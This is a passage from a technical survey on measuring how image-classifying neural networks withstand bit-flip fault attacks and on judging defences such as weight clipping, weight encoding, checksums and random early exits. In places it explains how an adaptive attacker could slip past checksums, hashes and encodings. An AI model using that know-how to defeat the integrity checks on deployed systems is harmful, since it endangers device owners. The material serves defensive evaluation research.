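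Research on adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes that fool a network, uses a similar idea. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run a pool of attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest change that any attack found. That step doesn't carry over to persistent faults in weights. Suppose one set of flips ruins the answers for half of the test images and another set ruins the other half. Picking the worse set for each image would give an accuracy of 0%, but no attacker achieves that with either set, because the flips stay in place for every image. The evaluator has to compute the accuracy for each complete set of flips first and take the minimum afterwards. (If the faults are transient and the attacker knows which image is coming, picking a set for each image is realistic.)

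Scionis and colleagues also measure how close one attack comes to the best result of the whole pool. Adapted to faults, their index is

(A(0) − M_a(S)) / (A(0) − M_min(S))

where M_a is the mean accuracy under attack a and M_min is the mean of the A_min curve. If clean accuracy is 90%, the standard search gives a mean of 70% and the full pool gives 50%, the index is 20/40, or 0.5. The standard search found only half of the damage. Even an index of 1 shows only that no other attack in the pool did better.

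One method computes areas up to the point where the pool's accuracy reaches zero. Curves for weight faults usually flatten near the accuracy of random guessing, so the evaluator has to choose the end point S.

### A worked example

The table shows the mean flip counts that Hector and colleagues published for their ResNet-20 and VGG-11 networks, averaged over the five training seeds. These averages and the figures derived from them below are new calculations, not results from their paper.

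| Accuracy to reach | ResNet-20, mean flips | VGG-11, mean flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.76 | 3.36 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 7.56 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 8.48 | 15.36 | 1.8 |
| 11% | 19.04 | 72.96 | 3.8 |

VGG-11 is ahead at every threshold, but its advantage grows from 1.2 to 3.8 times as the threshold falls. Joining the points with straight lines gives approximate values for the other summaries.

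| Budget S | A(S), ResNet-20 | A(S), VGG-11 | M(S), ResNet-20 | M(S), VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 76% | 81% | 82% |
| 10 | 23% | 42% | 53% | 65% |
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 16% | 22% |

The second table relies on several approximations:

- Both curves start at 88%. The average clean accuracies are actually 88.2% for ResNet-20 and 87.9% for VGG-11.
- A run reaches 75% at the first flip that takes it to 75% or below, so the true accuracy at that flip may be a few points lower.
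- Averaging the flips needed to reach an accuracy isn't quite the same as averaging the accuracies after a given number of flips.
- Accuracy stays at 11% once it gets there.

With a budget of three flips, the two architectures are nearly equal. With ten, VGG-11 is 19 points more accurate after the last flip and 12 points more accurate on average. With a hundred, both networks end at chance accuracy, so A(S) shows no difference, and the gap in mean accuracy is half what it was with ten because both curves are flat over most of the range. An author could therefore use the same 50 attacks to call VGG-11 slightly more robust or almost four times as robust.

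All these figures come from one search, which attacked only the weights. A stronger search, or faults in the biases, could change the ranking.

### Is the difference larger than the noise?

With only five seeds, some of VGG-11's lead could be luck. The margin of error on the difference between two averages over five networks is

t × √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between seeds and t is about 2.3 to 2.6 here, for 95% confidence.

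| Accuracy to reach | VGG-11's lead, in flips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.6 | ±1.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | ±2.1 |
| 25% | 6.9 | ±4.3 |
| 11% | 54 | ±33 |

The lead at 75% could easily be chance, while the other three are probably real. But the lead at 11% could be anything from about 20 to nearly 90 flips, so the ratio of 3.8 is a rough figure. (The flat end of the curve causes much of this spread, as explained earlier.)

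Checking whether two confidence bands overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. At the 50% threshold, the band runs from 2.9 to 7.1 flips for ResNet-20 and from 6.2 to 8.9 for VGG-11. The bands overlap, but the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

A band also needs a label, because readers often can't tell whether it shows the standard deviation or the uncertainty in the mean, or whether it covers training seeds, attack sets or both. Too few trials can undermine a comparison altogether. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study that found compressed networks tolerate faults better than uncompressed ones.

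### When curves cross

Averages can also hide a change of order between individual networks. The ResNet-20 from the fourth seed needed an average of 3.6 flips to fall to 75% accuracy, while the VGG-11 from the first seed needed 3.0. To fall to 50%, they needed about the same number, 6.6 and 6.8. To fall to 11%, the ResNet-20 needed far fewer than the VGG-11, 27.4 against 72.

An attacker who tries several attack sets and uses the shortest list of flips would find the ResNet-20 no harder to reduce to 75% accuracy than the VGG-11. All five attacks on this VGG-11 took three flips to reach 75%. The ResNet-20 took more on average, but its mean of 3.6 and standard deviation of 0.49 fit only one set of five whole numbers: 3, 3, 4, 4, 4. Two of its attacks therefore also took three flips.

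Many papers on weight faults publish only one point, so it is hard to know how often the curves cross. There is better evidence for adversarial examples. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four defended image classifiers against changes of three sizes. The classifier with the lowest error rate against the smallest changes (38%) had the highest against the largest (92%). Another classifier's error rate rose from 43% to 73%. All three sizes were within the range that papers normally use.

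They also proved that this can happen for almost any choice of test points. Given two sets of budgets with none in common, there can be data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget in the first set and the other wins at every budget in the second. Testing a few more budgets therefore can't guarantee the ranking at the ones in between. The size of an image change varies continuously, but faults come in whole numbers, so evaluators of weight faults can test every budget up to S. A greedy search does this in one run.

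Researchers studying adversarial examples have known for years that comparing defences at a single attack budget can mislead, but many still do it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used full curves to compare 16 defences under 15 attacks, but 12 of the 22 later papers that Risse and colleagues checked reported only one budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the standard budget shifted 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking, under one common measure of perturbation size.

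If two curves cross, the most useful thing to report is the number of faults at which they cross. An evaluator who is confident that the attacker can inject only fewer faults than this can choose the network that is more accurate in that range. If the attacker's limit could be on either side of the crossing, neither network is more robust in every case the evaluator has to consider.

### Different starting points and different floors

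A network that starts at 90% accuracy and one that starts at 75% are hard to compare, because the second may look worse at every number of faults without being any more sensitive to them. One solution is to compare only models with similar accuracy before faults are added. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (2026) does this for corrupted input bits, comparing a network built from logic gates with a conventional quantised one. They scored 80.7% and 79.8% without faults, and about 47% and 36% when about 10% of the input bits were wrong. The starting gap of 0.9 points is too small to explain the final gap of about 11.

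That study uses balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy. It is a good choice when some classes are rare. A damaged network that always gives the same answer scores 1/C when there are C classes, however common that answer is in the test set.

If no matched models are available, the evaluator can rescale each curve between its clean accuracy and its random-guess level g:

R(k) = (A(k) − g) / (A(0) − g)

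R is 1 without faults and 0 when the network does no better than guessing. The small person detector described earlier starts at 85.4% and would score 50% by guessing, so it has lost half of its useful accuracy when it falls to 67.7%. The small photo classifier starts at 78.0%, would score 11.2% by guessing, and reaches the same point at 44.6%. Without this correction, the person detector looks more robust than it is, because its relative accuracy drop can't go much above 0.41 even when it is guessing, while the photo classifier's can reach 0.86.

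Rescaling can also mislead, because it removes the difference in the networks' fault-free accuracy. With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so a network that starts at 60% and keeps 90% of its accuracy above chance ends at 55%. One that starts at 90% and keeps only 80% ends at 74%, and most users would prefer it. It makes sense to show both the original and the rescaled curves.

Averaging accuracy gains over several networks has a similar problem. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) reports that its method raised the accuracy of faulty networks by 42 points on average in a fixed-point format. In that format, clean accuracy is 51.2% for AlexNet and 66.9% for ResNet18, so a 42-point gain would be more than four fifths of the most AlexNet could recover, but less than two thirds of the most ResNet18 could.

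Thresholds can also be set relative to clean accuracy. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) notes that the result reported for EDEN, an earlier method, is the highest fault rate at which accuracy falls by less than 1%. That threshold measures the flat start of the curve, while a threshold of 11% accuracy measures its tail, so two papers that both report "tolerable faults" may be describing opposite ends of the curve.

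### Networks of different size

Suppose one network has a million bits and fails after 10 faults, and another has ten million bits and fails after 20. The second looks twice as robust if we count faults, but the first looks five times as robust if we divide the number of faults by the number of bits.

The share of faulty bits is the fair basis for comparing two curves when radiation causes the faults, and the number of faults suits attacks in which each fault has to be injected separately.

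Plotting accuracy against the wrong unit can make a network look more fragile or more robust even though its working part hasn't changed. If a million unused weights are added to a network, a worst-case search still finds the same ten bits, but they are now a smaller share of the total, so a curve plotted against the share of bits flipped makes the network look more fragile. With random faults, many flips now land in the unused weights and do nothing, so a curve plotted against the number of faults makes the network look more robust.

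Where nobody can count the wrong bits, as with some electromagnetic pulses, the number of attempts may be the only unit available.

### Choosing the budget

A budget should be based on what an attacker can do to the device. Security laboratories already rate the effort of a physical attack by giving points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and the number of devices needed. They score working out the attack and repeating it on another device separately, then add the two totals. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists the points. PSA Certified, a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, uses nearly the same table.

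GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) works through an example in which one glitch makes a chip accept unauthorised software. The attacker has to repeat the glitch on every device.

| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it on another device |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 3 | Up to a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
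| Devices needed | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The sum is 20 points. A chip must resist every attack of up to 15 points to pass Level 2, up to 20 for Level 3 and up to 24 for Level 4. This attack is at the Level 3 limit, so a chip must resist it to pass that level. If the attacker needs two successful glitches, the rating rises to 23 because repeating the attack takes longer. The example gives 6 points for "up to a week", but the scheme's table gives 4 for a week and 6 for a month. With 4 points the total would be 21, which is still above the Level 3 limit. Laser attacks usually score 21 or more.

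If faults in a neural network had similar ratings, the difference between one fault and two could decide whether a device passes Level 3. The larger difference between 19 and 73 flips, in the comparison of ResNet-20 and VGG-11, might not affect the result. The first few points on a curve should therefore get the most careful testing.

The time limits also suggest a way to calculate S. Suppose each fault works half the time, independently of the others, and an automated attempt takes ten seconds. If the faults are persistent, the attacker can retry each one separately, so ten faults take 20 attempts on average. If they are transient, all k faults have to work during the same run, which happens with probability 0.5^k. PSA Certified counts the time needed for a 50% chance of success and allows scripts to run 24 hours a day. By that rule, the attacker can manage 13 transient faults in a day,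 16 in a week and only 18 in a month.

The result depends heavily on how reliable each fault is. If each fault works 99% of the time, all 18 succeed in 83% of runs, and time hardly limits the attacker. The laser faults described earlier were highly repeatable, so for a laser, S probably depends more on how many useful bits the beam can reach than on time. The search that produces the curve should then choose only from those bits.

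### What a rating makes of worst-case assumptions

Most worst-case curves assume that the attacker knows every weight. ENISA's method assigns points to such knowledge according to how closely it is guarded. Information that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement adds 2 points to the score for developing an attack. Information restricted to particular teams inside the company adds 4, and more closely guarded information adds 6 or 9. These points normally count only once, because the first attacker can pass on a finished list of bits to attack. If all devices of one product have the same weights, that list may work on all of them.

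Using a test device with special features also adds points. Dumont and colleagues, for example, added code that signalled the laser. ENISA's document calls samples with trigger signals of this kind "open samples", and using them adds up to 9 points, depending on how tightly the manufacturer controls them. The laboratory also has to estimate the effort without such samples, and the lower total normally counts. Evaluators can therefore use a convenient test set-up without assuming that every attacker has one.

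Equipment categories can differ between schemes. ENISA classes workstations for electrical glitches as standard, and those for electromagnetic pulses and lasers as specialised. Classing the equipment as standard would lower the single-glitch example from 20 points to 16.

### Does any standard ask for these curves?

No standard or benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to require accuracy-versus-faults curves for neural networks. ENISA's current smartcard document, dated 16 December 2025, covers altered memory reads and skipped instructions, the same faults that laboratories inject into neural networks. However, it rates the effort an attack requires, not the accuracy that remains afterward. GlobalPlatform (2026) uses the same rating method in its plans for evaluating software.

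PSA Certified evaluates the chip's root of trust, the small set of hardware and software that the rest of the device relies on for security. The evaluation doesn't cover ordinary application software, and it assumes that an attacker can already run code alongside that software. If a network runs as ordinary application software, the chip's certificate is no evidence that the network resists faults.

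The benchmark by Scionis and colleagues ranks models by their full curves, but for altered images. A similar benchmark could be built for weight faults if it specified the fault model, which bits the attacker can reach and the maximum number of faults. Until then, an evaluator who wants a pass-or-fail result has to define failure first, for example as accuracy below 50% or one wrong answer from a door lock. The curve then shows how many faults cause that failure, and the points system can rate the effort of injecting them.

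### A reporting checklist

A published comparison should include:

- the fault model, how long faults last, and which weights, biases, scales and code they can reach
- what counts as one fault, and how many bits each network stores
- clean accuracy, the random-guess level and the number of test images
- the whole curve from zero faults to beyond S, with the reason for choosing S
- the number of faults needed to reach several thresholds, including runs that never got there
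- every attack tried, the effort spent on each, and the lowest accuracy found at each budget
- the number of training seeds and attack sets, and what any shaded band means
- crashes and missing answers, separately from wrong ones
- the results of individual runs, so that others can calculate a different summary

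## Defences judged by their curves

To find out what a defence achieves, an evaluator attacks the same network with and without it, using the same attack and the same fault budgets. The gain at a budget of S faults is

gain(S) = A(S) with the defence − A(S) without it

At S = 0 the formula gives the defence's effect on clean accuracy, which many defences lower a little. Some papers instead report how many times more faults the defended network withstands.

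Either figure can mislead if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attack designed for ordinary networks may fail on a defended one because of obstacles that an attacker who knew about the defence could easily avoid. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to counter it.

### Training a network to tolerate wrong bits

Weight clipping, which Stutz and colleagues use as the basis of their defences, keeps every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 during training.

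Small weights help because the training loss favours scoring the correct class far above the others, and a network with only small weights can reach a high score only by adding up many of them. Shrinking the weights without spreading the score this way wouldn't help, because the quantisation scale shrinks with them and flipping the top bit still moves a weight by about as much as the largest weight in the layer. Suppose a neuron must reach a total of 10 and all its inputs are 1. It could use ten weights of 1 or 200 weights of 0.05. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes the total by about 10% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

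Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to give the correct class a probability of only 90%, so that training would push it less towards using many weights. With 1% of its bits flipped at random, its error was 29%, compared with 13% for a clipped network trained in the usual way.

They then added faults to the training. Random bit error training flips a fixed share of the bits at every step. Adversarial bit error training runs ten iterations of their projected-gradient attack at every step and trains on both the damaged network and the intact one. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10, calculated from their test errors. Each is the lowest found in 80 attempts.

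| Defence | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Clipping | 94.7% | 79.5% | 39.2% | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| Clipping and random training | 94.6% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| Clipping and adversarial training | 94.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 44.9% | 22.6% |

With 320 flips, the undefended network is no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained one has a test error of 26.22%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.65 points. Training with random flips does almost as well at most budgets, and slightly better at 160 and 480 flips, possibly because it corrupts many more bits than the attacker does. With 2% of the bits flipped, each training step corrupts about 880,000 bits, including 110,000 most significant bits, while the attacker changes at most 640.

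The gains depend a good deal on the set-up:

- **Dataset.** On TinyImageNet, which is harder than CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network kept 39% accuracy after 160 flips, but every version was below 1% after 320.
- **Normalisation layers.** These networks use group normalisation. A clipped network with batch normalisation had an error of 89% after 160 flips from the ordinary Bit-Flip Attack, compared with 15% for the version with group normalisation.
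- **Fault pattern.** A network trained on one fixed pattern of faulty bits had an error of 7.4% on that pattern and 61.6% on random ones. Training on a single chip's measured faults is therefore risky, even if the pattern stays the same from day to day.

The smallest budget in the table, 160 flips, is also eight times Dumont and colleagues' limit of 20 faults for their laser attack. The undefended network collapses somewhere before 160 flips, and without knowing where, an evaluator can't tell how much the defence would help against a laser.

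### Giving each weight a longer code

In two's complement, flipping one bit can turn a small positive weight into a large negative one. *DeepNcode* stores each weight as a longer string of bits, chosen so that the changes attackers most often make require many flips.

For example, a 4-bit weight of 5 is normally stored as 0101, and flipping one bit turns it into −3 (1101). With *DeepNcode*'s 7-bit code, 5 becomes 0101110 and −3 becomes 1010001. These differ in all seven places, so the same change takes seven flips. The code for 8-bit weights works the same way and uses 12 to 14 bits per weight.

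The paper predicts that attackers will need about 6 times as many flips at 4 bits and 11 times as many at 8 bits. These factors are lower than the maximum distance between codes because some attacks change two or more bits of a weight, and those changes need fewer extra flips. The measured averages range from 3.7 to 8 times at 4 bits and from 7.5 to 13 times at 8 bits. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, the average number of flips the Bit-Flip Attack needed rose from 19 to 223.

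*DeepNcode* gets these figures from an attack on the unprotected network, by counting how many flips the same weight changes would take in the new code. An attacker who knew the code would look for changes that take fewer flips. Turning 5 into −8 (1111111) takes only three, and it moves the weight by 13 steps instead of 8. The code guarantees only that changing a weight to another valid value takes at least three flips, or four with the longer codes. Against an adaptive attack, the code might therefore multiply the number of flips needed in the 4-bit network by a factor closer to 3 than to 7.

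Encoding also takes a lot of memory for a microcontroller, increasing the size of the weights by 50% to 75% at 8 bits and 75% to 125% at 4 bits. On a desktop PC, decoding a small network took 37% as long as running it. *DeepNcode* proposes decoding only once in every thousand runs, but between decodings the program has to use an ordinary copy of the weights, which the encoding doesn't protect.

The threat model also fits microcontrollers poorly. It assumes that the decoding program is safe because most fault attacks can't reach the flash memory where it is stored. But Dumont and colleagues attacked flash memory with a laser, and Gaine and colleagues used both a laser and electromagnetic pulses to make a processor skip instructions.

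### Weights with only two values

Binarisation, the most extreme form of quantisation, restricts each weight to +1 or −1, multiplied by a scale, so no flip can produce an unusually large weight. The Bit-Flip Attack needed 19 times as many flips to ruin ResNet-20 when it was binarised, but the targeted attack in *T-BFA* cut the number of flips from 541 to 35.

In *DeepNcode*'s experiments, one version of the targeted attack took an average of 21.9 flips on an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-20. The networks and stopping rules may differ, but if the results are roughly comparable, binarisation multiplied the number of flips needed by about 1.6, far below the original 19.

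Binarisation can even help an attacker with a different aim. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoor attack, which makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the picture. For a similar success rate, the attack needed 206 bit flips in the ordinary network and only 50 in the binarised one.

Testing the clipped network with only the Bit-Flip Attack overestimated its accuracy after 320 flips by 36 points, which again shows the risk of relying on one attack. With adversarial training, the gap was still about 11 points, with 84% accuracy under the Bit-Flip Attack and 74% under the best projected-gradient attack.

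### Checksums and hashes

Some defences leave the weights alone and try to detect changes to them. Before deployment, the manufacturer computes a short signature from the weights and stores it. The device recomputes the signature while running and raises an alarm if the two differ.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divide the weights into groups and add up each group. If M is the sum, the signature consists of two bits:

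⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

If a group's weights sum to 300, its signature is 1, 0. Flipping the sign bit of a weight of 5 lowers the sum by 128, to 172, and changes the signature to 0, 1, so the device detects the fault. But if the attacker also changes a −20 in the same group to 108, the sum returns to 300 and the signature matches again. To make this harder, the defence uses a secret key to select which weights to negate before adding, and forms each group from weights in scattered positions.

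When the signature of a group of weights doesn't match, the device sets the whole group to zero. Most weights are already close to zero, so this does little harm if groups are small. Ten chosen bit flips lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 from 90% to 18%, and zeroing the flagged groups of eight weights brought it back to 81%.

The checksum targets the sign bit because the Bit-Flip Attack nearly always flips that bit. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who knows this and flips the bit worth 64 instead. Such a flip changes the second bit of the signature only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. But this attacker needs around 30 flips, rather than 10, to do the same damage. A third signature bit would catch these flips but would use 50% more signature memory.

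Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash, a short number computed from a long list of values. It starts from zero and processes the weights one by one:

new hash = T[old hash XOR weight]

XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. T is a shuffled table of the numbers 0 to 255. Each input to the table has a different output, so changing one weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, the hash stays the same in about 1 of 256 cases.

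To save time, the method hashes only the layers that the attack is most likely to choose. Hashing two layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on ResNet-20, although that result is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers the device checks. An adaptive attacker would use that knowledge to search the other 18 layers, but they tested the ordinary Bit-Flip Attack, which is not designed to avoid the checked layers.

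The table compares the costs. CRC is a standard error-detecting code that Li and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Method | Network | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | 8.2 KB | 5.3% |
| CRC (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | 28.7 KB | 27% |
| Hash of two layers (Javaheripi and Koushanfar) | ResNet-20 | 0.5 KB | 0.01% |
| Checksum (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 5.6 KB | 1.8% |
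| CRC (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | 36.4 KB | 9.7% |
| Hash of seven layers (Javaheripi and Koushanfar) | ResNet-18 | 1.8 KB | 0.01% |

None of these times comes from a real microcontroller. Li and colleagues simulated eight Cortex-M4F cores at 1 GHz with two levels of cache, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar used a much more powerful Cortex-A57 board. Their 0.01% looks small partly because the network itself was slow, taking 662 milliseconds per image.

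The memory figures carry over better. With groups of eight 8-bit weights, the checksum adds two bits for every 64, or about 3%, so a network with 77,700 weights would need some 2.4 KB. The added time depends on the type of layer. A convolutional layer may use each weight hundreds of times per image, so one extra addition or table lookup per weight adds little to the running time. A fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image, so checking a weight could take about as long as using it.

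Detection also depends on the attacker being unable to reach the signature. Both papers assume it is stored in secure on-chip memory, which makes sense against Rowhammer. On a microcontroller, though, all the memory is usually on the chip, and a laser or pulse may reach it. *DeepNcode* points out that one extra fault in a stored checksum would defeat the checksum method. An attacker could also try to make the processor skip the comparison. Anyone who can cause an alarm can also disable a device that shuts down at every alarm.

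### Faults that last for a single read

These checks may miss a transient fault. In Dumont and colleagues' experiment, the laser changed a weight only while the chip was fetching it from flash. If the device hashes its flash at start-up or between two pictures, it reads the correct weights and the hash matches. The fault appears only in the later read that feeds the multiplication.

To catch this fault, the program has to check the same copy of the weight that it multiplies. Li and colleagues' method comes close to this, because it checks weights after the processor has fetched them into its cache. A small microcontroller without a data cache could add each weight to the checksum straight after loading it. But the checksum would be complete only at the end of the group, so the program would have to hold back the layer's output until then. A convolutional layer may also load the same weight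 again at every position in the picture, and the program would have to check every load.

The alternative is to copy a layer's weights into SRAM, check the copy and run the layer from it. This takes memory that the activations need, and the check would still miss later faults in SRAM.

Hommes and colleagues describe the laser attacks on Cortex-M3 flash as causing faults while the model loads. If a device copies the whole network into RAM at startup, a transient fault during copying leaves a persistent error in RAM. Hashing the network in RAM would detect this error, but hashing the flash would not.

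The longer codes of *DeepNcode* might work well against read-time faults if the program decoded every weight as it read it. A laser spot over one bit line changes at most one bit in each 32-bit word, and a single wrong bit never produces a valid code. None of the papers on these defences reports a test with such faults, so this still needs checking on a real chip.

### Range limits and random exits

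Abumandour and colleagues tested two further defences against random flips in the high-precision tensors, such as the 32-bit biases. They applied the same flips to each network with and without the defence.

The first defence was Ranger, a form of range restriction that records the largest value each activation layer produces on a sample of the training data and clips anything above it. It made no difference on any of the six image and speech networks, because in 91% of the activation layers its limits were the two ends of the 8-bit range. Range restriction can do more for floating-point networks, which have no such built-in limit.

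Abumandour and colleagues also tried tighter limits, with a separate range for each channel at every step of the network. The attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on five of the networks. On ResNet50, the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5%.

The second defence is Aegis, in which Wang and colleagues attach small extra classifiers to the hidden layers so that the network can answer without running its later layers. For each picture, the device chooses at random which of these classifiers it may use. They also train the extra classifiers on the outputs of a damaged network. Aegis is meant to stop attacks that plant a backdoor or change the answer for one picture. These attacks tend to concentrate their bit flips in the last layer or one other important layer.

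Such an attacker can't know which exit a picture will take from the network. If a network has nine equally likely exits and the attacker ruins only the last, eight answers in nine are unaffected. According to Abumandour and colleagues, the Bit-Flip Attack needs up to 38.4 times as many flips to reduce a network to guessing when Aegis protects it.

Against random flips in the high-precision tensors, the defence raised the median on ResNet18 only from 4 to 6, and every attack run still succeeded. Most of the targeted tensors are in the first convolution and the first group of layers after it, which feed at least eight of the nine exits, so one wrong bias there damages nearly every possible answer. When Abumandour and colleagues trained the exits on flips from this attack, the median rose to 10, but 99% of runs still succeeded.

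The attack used the same flips as on the undefended network, without adapting them to the defence. It succeeded because Aegis doesn't protect the values that those flips change. Memory would also be a problem on a small device, because *DeepNcode* reports that Aegis's extra classifiers can more than triple the memory a small network needs.

### Protecting the biases

Most published defences cover only the weights, as Abumandour and colleagues point out. Clipping limits the effect of any one weight, the longer codes protect 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and the checksum checks for flipped sign bits in 8-bit weights. None of these protects against a flipped high bit in a 32-bit bias unless the designer extends it to cover biases. Binarising the biases along with the weights would reduce accuracy too much.

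Closing the gap may take little extra memory. The high-precision tensors hold less than a tenth of the parameter bits in all six networks, so keeping three copies of them and taking a majority vote on each bit would add at most 19% to the parameter memory. An attacker would then have to corrupt the same bit in two copies, although a fault during or after the vote could still corrupt the value the network uses.

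It might also be possible to store biases with fewer bits. Stutz and colleagues quantised every parameter to 8 bits, including the biases, and still reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They did the calculations in floating point, so the result may not hold for a device that uses only integers. Because their biases were 8-bit, we can learn little from their curves about how a clipped network with 32-bit biases would behave.

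### Physical tests

Almost all the evidence for these defences comes from simulated flips. For microcontroller-style memory, Stutz and colleagues came closest to testing on real hardware. They applied maps of the bits that failed in two SRAM chips at low voltage to a network with clipping and random training. With about 1% of the bits wrong, its error was 7% for one chip and 9% for the other, whose faults ran along columns and mostly turned 0s into 1s. These faults are accidental, so the result is encouraging for reliability but is little evidence of robustness to a laser aimed at chosen bits.

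No defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been both designed for 8-bit networks on microcontrollers and tested against lasers, pulses or glitches. The fault-aware training of Vinck and colleagues suits small networks, but it deals with accidental faults and assumes the hardware already protects the 32-bit values. Chips can also carry sensors that detect the disturbance itself, such as the glitch detectors that Breier and colleagues cite. These sensors don't depend on which value the fault hits, so they could complement defences that protect only weights.

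A physical test could easily change the ranking of the defences. The electromagnetic pulses that Breier and colleagues fired at a memory chip corrupted about 15% of the bytes. If the damaged bytes were spread independently, about 73% of groups of eight weights would contain at least one. A checksum would almost certainly detect the attack, but zeroing every damaged group would erase most of the weights in the attacked memory. This recovery method, which restored ResNet-20 to 81% accuracy after ten flips, would probably fail, and the device would need to reload a clean copy of the network.
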